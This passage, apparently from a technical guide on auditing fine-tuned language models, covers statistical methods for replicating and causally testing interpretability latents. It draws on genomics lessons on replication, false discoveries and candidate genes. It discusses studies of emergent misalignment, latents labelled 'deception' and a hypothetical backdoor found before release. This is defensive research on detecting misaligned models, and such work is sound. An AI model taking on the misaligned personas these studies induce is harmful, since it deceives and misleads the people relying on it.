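Renewing the training run doesn't replace the other kinds. A standard crosscoder would wrongly label many shared latents as chat-only in every new run.

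A failed confirmation also means something different in each row. If a latent rises on medical questions but not on legal ones, the original finding may be correct but narrower than the auditor thought. The working group makes a similar point about genetics, where a variant linked to a disease in several studies of one population may not be linked to it in another.

An auditor with a limited budget could first retest a latent with several things changed at once, such as the prompts, the seed and the method. A latent that passes has held up under all the changes together. If it fails, the auditor can change them one at a time to find which one mattered.

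### Agreement between methods and between studies

In Rezapour's comparison, the programs DESeq2 and edgeR agreed much more when they had more data. Both compared infant blood cells exposed to a respiratory virus with unexposed cells. With five samples per group, DESeq2 found essentially every gene that edgeR found, but edgeR found only 35% of the genes that DESeq2 found. With 45 per group, each program found at least 95% of the other's genes. But the virus had a strong effect, and in the melanoma data that Li and colleagues analysed, the two programs agreed on only 36 genes out of hundreds, even with more than 50 samples per group.

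Flaws in a dataset can also affect both methods that analyse it, so agreement across datasets is stronger evidence. Rezapour used four separate studies of COVID-19 patients, kept the genes that a program flagged in three of them, and tested these on the fourth. Between 83% and 96% of the genes confirmed with one program were also confirmed with the other. The choice of method may therefore matter less to an auditor who requires a latent to change in several datasets.

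Rezapour was more interested in the genes that held up for only one program. On the held-out studies, edgeR's sets of these genes had an average AUC of 0.99 and DESeq2's had 0.91, where 1 is perfect separation of patients from healthy people and 0.5 is guessing. Rezapour concludes that edgeR's findings generalise better. These AUCs are weak evidence about false discoveries, which the study didn't estimate, as Rezapour acknowledges. There were only four rounds, which reused the same four studies, and edgeR's sets were usually larger. The comparison also didn't include random sets of genes, which might separate the groups well too because COVID-19 changes so much in the blood.

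### Matching a latent in a second dictionary

Before testing a latent in a retrained dictionary, the auditor has to find its counterpart there. The number 4,012 can't identify it, because the new dictionary started from different weights, and a similar description isn't enough either. The working group describes a similar problem in genetics. Several European studies appeared to confirm a link between the gene DTNBP1 and schizophrenia, but each reported different risk variants within the gene, so it was unclear whether they had confirmed anything. If two dictionaries each contain a changed "deception" latent, it may be just as unclear whether one finding confirms the other.

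A safer procedure fixes the match before looking at any change:

1. Compare the candidate's direction with every direction in the new dictionary, using cosine similarity.
2. On text set aside for matching, check that the best match fires on the same tokens.
3. Check that the candidate is also the best match in the other direction, from the new dictionary to the old.
4. Only then test whether the matched latent changed, in the predicted direction and by a similar amount.

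An auditor who first searches the new dictionary for a changed latent on the right subject is running a second scan, and will often find one. The similarity should also be well above chance. In Gemma 3 1B's 1,152-dimensional space, the closest of 65,536 random directions to a given latent's direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.13. The real baseline is higher because learned directions cluster together. The auditor can estimate it from pairs of latents that fire on unrelated text. Paulo and Belrose's cutoff of 0.7 is comfortably above chance.

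Many candidates won't have a counterpart in the second dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* found a match rate of 54.5% for its largest dictionary. At that rate, an auditor could test about 97 of the 178 candidates. The other 81 would have failed to replicate as latents, but the models may still have changed in that region of activation space. To check, the auditor can measure how strongly both models' activations on new text point along the candidate's original direction. This needs no second dictionary, but it can't show that the direction is a natural unit of the model.

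### Counting replications with partial conjunction

Suppose the auditor tests a candidate latent in four text domains and gets four p-values. Combining them into one, as a meta-analysis does, can give a tiny p-value even if the latent changed in only one domain. The partial-conjunction tests that Benjamini and Heller proposed in 2008 are more useful because they test whether the effect is present in at least u of n studies, against the null hypothesis that it is present in fewer than u.

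The test ignores the u − 1 smallest p-values and asks whether the remaining ones still contain evidence of an effect. If the studies are independent, Fisher's method can combine them:

−2 × (ln p₍ᵤ₎ + ln p₍ᵤ₊₁₎ + … + ln p₍ₙ₎)

If none of the remaining studies has an effect, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with 2(n − u + 1) degrees of freedom. Benjamini and colleagues applied the test to the diabetes variants, which four research groups had measured. For the variant in FTO, the four p-values were 0.00000002, 0.00000054, 0.017 and 0.25.

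| Claim about the FTO variant | p-value |
|---|---|
| It has an effect in at least one study | 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| In at least two | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| In at least three | 0.0275 |
| In all four | 0.25 |

An ordinary meta-analysis would report the smallest number in the table, which provides no evidence of replication. The evidence for two studies is very strong, but the evidence for three would be modest even without correcting for the other variants.

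Fisher's method is wrong for four dictionaries run on the same prompts, because their p-values are dependent. The auditor can instead use (n − u + 1) × p₍ᵤ₎, which is valid under any dependence and gives 0.034 for the third row. A candidate without a match in one dictionary should get a p-value of 1 there, since dropping that dictionary would make replication look easier than it was. If the original scan counts as one of the n studies, the correction must cover all 65,536 latents, not just the 178.

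Dickhaus, Heller and colleagues write in *A procedure for multiple testing of partial conjunction hypotheses* that the usual corrections can make these tests extremely conservative when there are many candidates. For two studies, the p-value for a change in both is the larger of the two individual p-values. If a latent changed in neither, this larger p-value falls below 0.05 only 0.25% of the time, so the test is 20 times stricter than it needs to be for such latents. Dickhaus and colleagues suggest first discarding candidates with large partial-conjunction p-values, then correcting only among the rest, with an allowance for that selection.

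### Candidate genes and the turn to genome-wide scans

Before geneticists could scan the whole genome cheaply, they tested genes that seemed likely to matter. For depression, the favourite was SLC6A4, which is involved in transporting serotonin. When early findings didn't replicate consistently, many researchers proposed that the gene mattered only for people under stress, or that they had tested the wrong variant of it. Samples were small, with a median of 345 people across 103 studies of interactions between genes and environment. In those studies, 96% of new results were statistically significant, compared with 27% of replication attempts.

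In 2019, geneticists tested the 16 most-studied variants in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people, following an analysis plan they had registered in advance. They looked at eight measures of depression but deliberately kept the significance threshold lenient by correcting only for the 16 variants. One variant passed the threshold on one measure, with an effect so small that detecting it reliably would take over 100,000 people. None of the interactions with stress or hardship passed. As a group, 18 well-known candidate genes were no more strongly linked to depression than other genes.

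A large replication with a fixed plan, or a comparison with genes that nobody had a theory about, would have exposed the problem years earlier. In a model audit, a latent that somebody has labelled "deception" is the equivalent of a candidate gene. Testing such latents first is legitimate, but the auditor should publish the results for all of them and check whether they changed more than unlabelled latents that fire about as often. The auditor should also be wary of rescuing a failed candidate by finding a subset of prompts on which it works.

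Genome-wide studies replaced candidate genes with a scan of everything and a much stricter threshold. According to *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium chose its threshold in 2007 by assuming that one variant in 100,000 has a real effect, that a study detects half of these, and that ten discoveries should be real for every false one:

(1/100,000) × 0.5 / threshold = 10

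This gives a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The consortium reported 21 associations, and other researchers have since replicated nearly all of them. Geneticists later settled on 5 × 10⁻⁸, which *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* explains as a Bonferroni correction for a million independent tests. The editors of the journal *PLoS Genetics* require it for most human studies, ideally with independent replication (Barsh, Copenhaver and colleagues, *Guidelines for Genome-Wide Association Studies*, 2012).

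An auditor should follow the consortium's reasoning but recalculate the threshold. In the running example, one latent in 328 has changed. With 80% power, the consortium's formula then gives a threshold of about 0.00024, close to the cutoff that produced the 178 candidates.

Even a real discovery can fail to pass the same threshold twice. According to *Replication of Known and Identification of Novel Associations in Biobank-Scale Datasets*, researchers have found only 40% of reported associations again at genome-wide significance. The rate can be this low even when the associations are real. In the running example, only about a third of the *real* candidates would pass the full Bonferroni threshold a second time. The 2019 depression analysis offers a fairer test. It took the 16 strongest variants from a genome-wide study and tested them in new people at 0.05/16. Three passed, and the researchers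 had expected between two and seven given the size of the new sample.

### Errors that fresh data would repeat

Some serious errors in genomics came from bookkeeping. *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) investigated a method from Duke University for choosing cancer drugs. The method compared gene activity in cell lines that a drug killed with activity in cell lines that survived it, and used the genes that differed to predict which patients would respond. Other papers reported successful validations, and by 2009 clinical trials were using the predictions to assign patients to treatments.

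Baggerly and Coombes had to reconstruct the analyses from the published data, because the papers didn't describe them fully. They found these errors, among others:

- For several drugs, someone had swapped the labels "sensitive" and "resistant", so that an accurate prediction would favour patients who wouldn't benefit.
- The gene list for the drug cisplatin was off by one row. Shifting it back recovered 41 of its 45 entries. The other four included the DNA-repair genes that the paper had cited as a reason to believe the result, and the arrays used hadn't even measured two of the four.
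- In one test set of 122 samples, only 84 were distinct, and some appeared as both sensitive and resistant.
- In a validation study, the laboratory had processed the two treatment groups on different dates. The best reported prediction had an AUC of 0.943, but Baggerly and Coombes got 0.348, which is worse than guessing.

The first of these problems had survived two published corrections.

The same kinds of error can occur in a model scan. One program may number latents from 0 and another from 1, so the auditor reads the passages for latent 4,011 and reports latent 4,012. If the code swaps the original and fine-tuned models, it reports every increase as a decrease. Confirmation on new prompts would miss both errors because the same code would repeat them. The auditor can catch them by scanning a planted-change model and checking that the right latent moves in the right direction. The auditor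 can also search for duplicate prompts in minutes.

The most general safeguard is for someone else to repeat the analysis from the raw data, but this is often impossible. Two teams of analysts both tried to reproduce one table or figure from each of 18 gene-activity papers published in *Nature Genetics* in 2005 and 2006. They reproduced two, partly reproduced six and couldn't reproduce the other ten, mostly because the data weren't available. To repeat a model audit, a second person needs the prompts, the dictionary weights, the code and exact copies of both models. If the developer can't release the models, it could let an outside team run the code on the developer's computers.

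### When random sets do as well

A finding can replicate even when researchers have misinterpreted it. Many cancer studies show that the activity of a set of genes related to some process, such as wound healing, predicts how long breast cancer patients survive, and conclude that the process matters in the disease. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, found that gene sets unrelated to cancer, including one for the effect of laughter after a meal and one for social defeat in mice, also predicted survival.

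They then compared 47 published sets with random sets of the same size. Of the 47, 28 predicted survival no better than expected from random sets, and 11 did worse than the typical random set. More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes were significant predictors. The main reason was that fast-growing tumours are more dangerous, and the activity of over half the genes measured rose or fell with the rate of cell division. Adjusting for that rate removed almost all of the predictive power, but removing the known cell-division genes from a set didn't, because the activity of so many other genes also varied with the rate.

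Comparing the published gene sets with random sets guards against this problem, whereas testing them on new patients would not have exposed it. When Venet and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second group of patients, the published sets generally predicted survival less strongly, but they ranked in almost the same order, with a correlation of at least 0.97.

Fine-tuning could easily have an effect like this. If it makes answers longer or more formal, thousands of latents will shift together, and almost any group of 100 will distinguish the two models. An auditor who claims that 20 "deception" latents predict misbehaviour should check how well 1,000 random groups of 20 latents predict it, using groups that fire about as often as the original 20.

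Random sets also show that several replications prove little if the search was large enough. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* describes a search through more than five million random gene sets. Of these, 1,138 predicted survival in all three patient groups used to check them, but none predicted it in a fourth. An auditor who keeps only the latents that change in three text domains has used those domains for selection and needs a fourth to confirm the result.

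### When only one training run exists

Geneticists have a similar problem with very rare diseases, where there may be no more patients to study. *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations* recommends judging findings about these diseases as rigorously as possible and using other kinds of evidence, such as laboratory experiments. It also accepts a lower standard of replication when a finding is urgent and an effective remedy is available.

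An auditor with one fine-tuned model can still complete the first four rows of the replication table and test whether changing a latent alters the model's behaviour. If the developer shares the training data, repeating only the last and shortest stage of training several times would show how much that stage varies, but not how much earlier stages do. The auditor can also publish a list of up to 12 latents with predicted directions. Anyone who later trains five suspect and five harmless models could then test the claim about the training recipe without another scan.

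Urgency can justify acting on a finding before replicating it. If a latent suggests that a model about to be released has a backdoor, delaying the release for a week does little harm compared with missing the backdoor. The report should still describe the finding as unreplicated.

### What model diffing has replicated so far

Most results about individual latents have been replicated in only one way. Jiralerspong and Bricken's latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three crosscoders they trained, but all three compared the same two models. The OpenAI team that studied emergent misalignment averaged each latent's change over nine misaligned models, so its evidence comes from several training runs. However, a large rise in only three of the nine could produce a high average. A partial-conjunction test would show how many of the models each latent rose in.

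Chen and colleagues' 20 supervised fine-tuning runs provide the best evidence from repeated runs of one training recipe, but they don't confirm that any particular latent changed.

Minder and colleagues found that some latents in crosscoders for several models falsely appear to be chat-only. This error is the most widely replicated result about specific latents.

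## Testing whether the selected features affect behaviour

Training can change a latent that has no influence on what the model does. Comparing activations in two models can show that training changed a latent, but the claim that the latent makes the model give harmful advice is about what would happen if somebody altered it. The two claims have separate null hypotheses, so controlling the FDR for the first doesn't limit errors in the second. In the running example, 160 of the 178 candidates are real changes. If only 10 of those affect a particular behaviour, an auditor who describes all 178 candidates as causes of it is wrong about 168 of them, or 94%.

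*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* compared models fine-tuned on subtly harmful advice with models fine-tuned on good advice. The researchers read the descriptions of the latents that had shifted most and chose about 30 per model that looked relevant to misalignment. Only 20% of these latents produced misaligned answers when used to steer a well-behaved model, and those that had shifted more were no more effective. Many of the top-ranked latents in *Delta-Crosscoder*'s steering tests also had no effect.

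A latent can also influence behaviour without having changed. For example, both models may represent a harmful request in the same way, but training may have changed how later layers use it.

Interventions can support two claims that a comparison of activations can't:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Training changed the latent | Compare its activation in the two models |
| The latent can produce the behaviour | Add its direction to the original model |
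| The fine-tuned model depends on the latent | Remove the latent from the fine-tuned model |

A latent may pass one of the intervention tests and fail the other. In *Data Attribution*, the latents that produced the most misalignment in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B didn't consistently reduce it when the researchers subtracted them from misaligned models. Conversely, in OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), many of the latents that best restored good behaviour in misaligned models caused little misalignment when subtracted from the original model. Steering also can't confirm that training changed a latent, because adding the latent's direction can alter behaviour even if training didn't affect that latent.

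### What activation scores can't identify

Guo and colleagues studied whether the scores that researchers use to rank latents can predict the effect of an intervention. Their target is the intervention attribution, which approximates the effect of a specific edit on the model's output:

attribution = average over prompts of Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

Here H contains the activations on one prompt, F(H) is the output, such as the log-probability of the right answer, and Δ(H) is the edit. Steering makes the same edit on every prompt, while the edit in ablation depends on how active the latent is. The gradient ∇F(H) measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each activation. Computing it takes one backward pass per prompt, the same kind of calculation used to adjust the weights in training.

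Scores based only on observed activations and outputs provably can't, in general, determine the effect of an edit. Suppose that two latents, x₁ and x₂, always have equal activations, and that the output equals x₂. The data would look the same if the output equalled x₁. Adding 1 to x₁ would change the output by 1 if the output equals x₁, but would not change it if the output equals x₂. No correlation, difference in means or significance test can distinguish these cases. The general proof adds a term to F that is zero on every observed activation but not along the direction of the edit. This leaves the observed data unchanged, but the effect of the edit can become any number.

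The proof applies only if the edit moves the activations in a direction in which they didn't vary across the prompts. This was nearly always true in Guo and colleagues' evaluation, partly because each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members. Thousands of varied prompts would leave fewer such directions. Even then, the scores could mislead, for example if the output depends instead on a second latent that usually rises with the first.

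They then measured the problem on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using one SAE per model and eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital. For each latent that passed their corrected selection test, they used a linear probe to estimate how much the output should change after an edit. The attribution for steering was typically 3% to 5% as large as the probe's estimate.

The gradient correctly predicted whether ablating a single latent would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of the cases where ablation had any effect, depending on the model. The probe was correct in 17% to 35% of them. It did worse than guessing partly because it used only the last token, so it predicted no change for latents that never fire there, and the scoring counts a prediction of no change as wrong. Such cases were rare on Llama, but the probe was still right only 35% of the time on that model.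 The Llama figure comes from just 23 pairs of latent and task.

The gradient's predictions remained accurate for steering as strong as a latent's highest observed activation, but became inaccurate for most latents at five times that strength. The experiments also measured the probability of one fixed answer, which is much simpler than a behaviour such as deception.

Attribution can still give an auditor a better shortlist. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) studied a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer to the same prompt, and ranked latents by the difference in attribution. The top 100 included more latents that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than the 100 latents with the largest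 difference in activation. However, the method needs examples of the behaviour, so an auditor can't use it to find a problem nobody has noticed. It also uses only one model, so it doesn't show that training changed the latents it ranks highly.

### Strong associations without a causal role

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gave GPT-2 sentences in which one person hands something to another, and the model had to name the recipient. The latent most strongly associated with failure was described as "cryptographic keys". It fired almost only when the object was "the keys", and GPT-2 failed on 42 of those 45 prompts, compared with 19 of the other 255. Removing the latent lowered the number of correct answers among the 45 from three to two, whereas the number should have risen if the word disrupted the task by activating a concept from encryption. The word "keys" does cause failures,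 but apparently not through this latent alone. Without the "keys" prompts, the number of latents that passed the correction for multiple testing fell from 146 to five, although the test also had less power with only 19 failures left.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, examined latents that seem to represent reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents that best distinguished worked solutions from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of each latent's most activating tokens, often words such as "wait" or "let", into text without any reasoning. This alone raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the latents. They tried several ways of inserting the tokens and counted the strongest result for each latent, so some of the weaker effects may be due to chance. But in the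 14 main combinations, 23% to 66% of the latents showed a large effect, which chance can't explain.

They used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to examine 248 of the remaining latents. For each latent, the model tried to write text without reasoning that activated it, and to paraphrase worked solutions so that they didn't. It classified none of the latents as genuine reasoning latents. The test is demanding, and applying it to latents with a well-established meaning would show whether any can pass.

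Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with three of the top latents and describe the effect on two exams as minimal or slightly harmful. But steering with one latent cut accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 37.9% to 13.6%. That latent may matter for reasoning, or steering this strongly may damage the model in any direction. Steering in random directions at the same strength would help distinguish these explanations.

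### Where selection enters OpenAI's screen

In five steps, Wang and colleagues arrived at the ten latents that they linked to emergent misalignment in GPT-4o:

1. They kept the 1,000 latents whose average activation rose most on 44 prompts.
2. They steered the original model with each latent at a fixed strength, 0.4 times the typical size of the activations. A language model graded the answers for misalignment.
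3. They kept the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment.
4. They tried 15 strengths for each of the 40 and used the highest one at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent.
5. They kept the ten latents with the strongest effects.

Step 1 considers only increases in activation. When OpenAI later tested the 1,000 latents with the largest decreases, it found one linked to the ordinary assistant persona. Adding this latent back brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models.

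Steps 3 and 5 pick the highest of many noisy scores, so the winner's curse applies again. Suppose that none of the 1,000 latents has an effect, that the model answers each of the 44 prompts once per latent, and that the grader wrongly calls 1% of answers misaligned. About ten latents would still have at least three of their 44 answers called misaligned, a score of about 7% or more. Retesting the final ten latents on new prompts would remove this bias, but the main scores come from the same prompts and grader that selected the latents.

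Step 4 causes less of a problem because it sets the strength according to how coherent the answers are. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* instead uses the strength that gives the most misalignment while the answers remain coherent, which favours results that are high by chance.

Wang and colleagues' main finding is unlikely to be a product of selection. The ten latents also reduced misalignment when subtracted from models that were already misaligned, which latents with no effect wouldn't do. Wang and colleagues then repeated step 1 using examples from the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts. The four strongest latents, one for a toxic persona and three for sarcasm, still ranked in the top 100. Two of the final ten fell outside the top 1,000, so the evidence for the weaker latents depends more on the choice of prompts.

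### Errors in steering tests

Each latent that the auditor steers is a new hypothesis, and each steering strength adds another chance of a false positive. Suppose the auditor tries ten strengths on each of the 178 candidates, with fresh answers each time, and counts a latent as causal if any strength gives a p-value below 0.05. If none of the candidates affects the behaviour, an average of 71 would still be counted as causal.

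Answers to the same question aren't independent either. *Data Attribution* sampled 30 answers to each of eight questions. If two answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.2, the 240 answers are equivalent to only about 35 independent ones.

A language-model judge can add bias as well as noise, because strong steering often garbles text, which the judge may mistake for hostile text. Wang and colleagues suspected something similar in models they had fine-tuned on human-written data, where misalignment scores rose with incoherence. Filtering out incoherent answers doesn't fully solve this. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that standard checks for repetition and length detected no breakdown in some steered text whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal.

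Steering in random directions reduced the variety of the vocabulary by about a third. Since strong steering in almost any direction has some effect, the null hypothesis should be that steering with the latent has no more effect than steering in a comparable direction.

The strength of steering can change what a latent appears to represent. One latent in Qwen3 1.7B had a description about AI disclaimers. Without steering, 87.5% of the answers to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer. At a moderate strength, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though most of those answers weren't fully coherent. At twice that strength, none of the answers contained a disclaimer.

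The result can also depend on the type of ablation. In *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1*, a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, setting an attention head's output to zero cut a latent's activation by 57%, while replacing the output with its average raised the activation by 7%. An auditor who tries both and reports the clearer result has made another choice without correcting for it.

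### A controlled steering test

A test that avoids most of these problems could work as follows:

1. Before generating any answers, fix the candidates, the prompts, the judge's instructions, the expected direction of each effect, the type of ablation and one or two strengths. Choose the strengths using other latents.
2. Prepare two sets of controls. One contains random directions with the same length as the candidates' directions, and the other contains unselected latents that fire about as often and shifted about as much.
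3. Run the candidates and controls on the same new prompts.
4. Shuffle all the answers and hide which condition each came from before the judge grades them. Ask people to check a sample from every condition.
5. Average the grades for each prompt, then average over prompts. Calculate each candidate's p-value with the formula from the test against random networks, using the controls in place of the networks.
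6. Correct these p-values for the number of candidates and strengths.

Steering along random directions shows how a change of this size affects the model. Matching the random directions to the selected feature by length alone may not be enough, because the distortion also depends on the angle between the change and the existing activations. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore checked both the size and the angle of the activations after steering.

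Random directions are also a weak comparison, since most have little to do with anything the model represents, and unselected latents are a stricter one. For three of its models, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* steered with 50 latents drawn at random from the same strongly shifted group as the selected ones. Their highest coherent misalignment rates averaged at most 0.2%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the latents that researchers had chosen by their descriptions. The descriptions therefore helped to identify causes of misalignment when the size of the shift did not. However, the researchers tried extra steering strengths for promising latents, which may have given the chosen group a small advantage.

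With 20 candidates, one strength and a Bonferroni correction at 5%, a candidate can pass only if there are at least 399 random control directions. With 178 candidates, the minimum rises to 3,559, so it makes sense to steer with a short list. All the candidates can share the same controls if every direction has the same length.

### Paired ablations with early stopping

Generating and grading answers is expensive, so an auditor would like to stop as soon as the evidence is clear. But checking an ordinary p-value after every prompt and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false positives. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (2026), Khera avoids this problem by using e-values. The method compares the model's output with and without the latent and, as results come in, updates an e-process, a running measure of evidence that is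 a valid e-value whenever the researcher stops. Khera then applies the e-BH procedure to all the latents.

The main test used GPT-2 and the same kind of task as the study of "the keys". Six of the 89 candidates passed at an FDR of 5%, which required each to have an e-value of at least 297. Five of the six had published interpretations that fit the task. On synthetic data with known answers, the method made no false discoveries in ten runs and was better at finding latents with larger effects. The absence of false discoveries is reassuring, but also suggests that the method is cautious and may miss weak effects.

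Knockoffs selected none of the 89 latents, but this is weak evidence about which method is better, because knockoffs don't test the effect of removing a latent. If Khera also ran them at a 5% false discovery rate, they could only select at least 20 latents or none, so they would have selected none if only six mattered. Enkhbayar's 129 discoveries came from a different task, with more candidates and a looser rate of 10%.

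Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, show that e-BH can lose its guarantee when the decision to stop early depends on the results for all the latents. An e-process that is valid for an auditor who watches only one latent may not be valid for one who watches all of them. The guarantee holds if each e-process is valid given everything the auditor has observed (*Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection*, 2026). This condition should hold if the auditor draws prompts at random and sets each bet before seeing the next prompt, but it may fail if the auditor chooses later prompts based on earlier results.

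Khera's results don't show whether training changed the six latents or how well the method works for free-form behaviour, where a judge's mistakes would add noise to every comparison.

### When several latents do the same job

Removing one latent at a time can miss real causes. If either of two latents is enough to trigger a behaviour, each looks irrelevant when removed alone, because the other still triggers it. This may explain the failed ablation of the "cryptographic keys" latent, since other latents fired on the same prompts. Alternatively, the damage may already have happened in an earlier layer.

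Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found this kind of redundancy among three latents in Qwen3 1.7B. With any one of them suppressed, the model could still write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre. When they suppressed all three, some answers kept their grammar but had placeholders where the content should be. They counted 7 such answers out of 72, compared with 6 out of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount, so the size of the distortion doesn't explain the damage.

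Testing every combination isn't practical, because 178 candidates form 15,753 pairs and 924,176 groups of three. The auditor can group similar latents in advance and remove each group as a unit. Another option is to remove all 178 together and, if the behaviour disappears, put them back one at a time to see which ones restore it. Removing so many latents could damage the model in general, so the auditor should compare the result with removing 178 unselected latents that fire about as often.

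Redundancy is less of a problem for steering than for ablation, because adding one latent's direction can produce the behaviour even if other latents could also produce it. If adding a latent has an effect but removing it does not, the auditor should report both results and not describe the latent as inactive.
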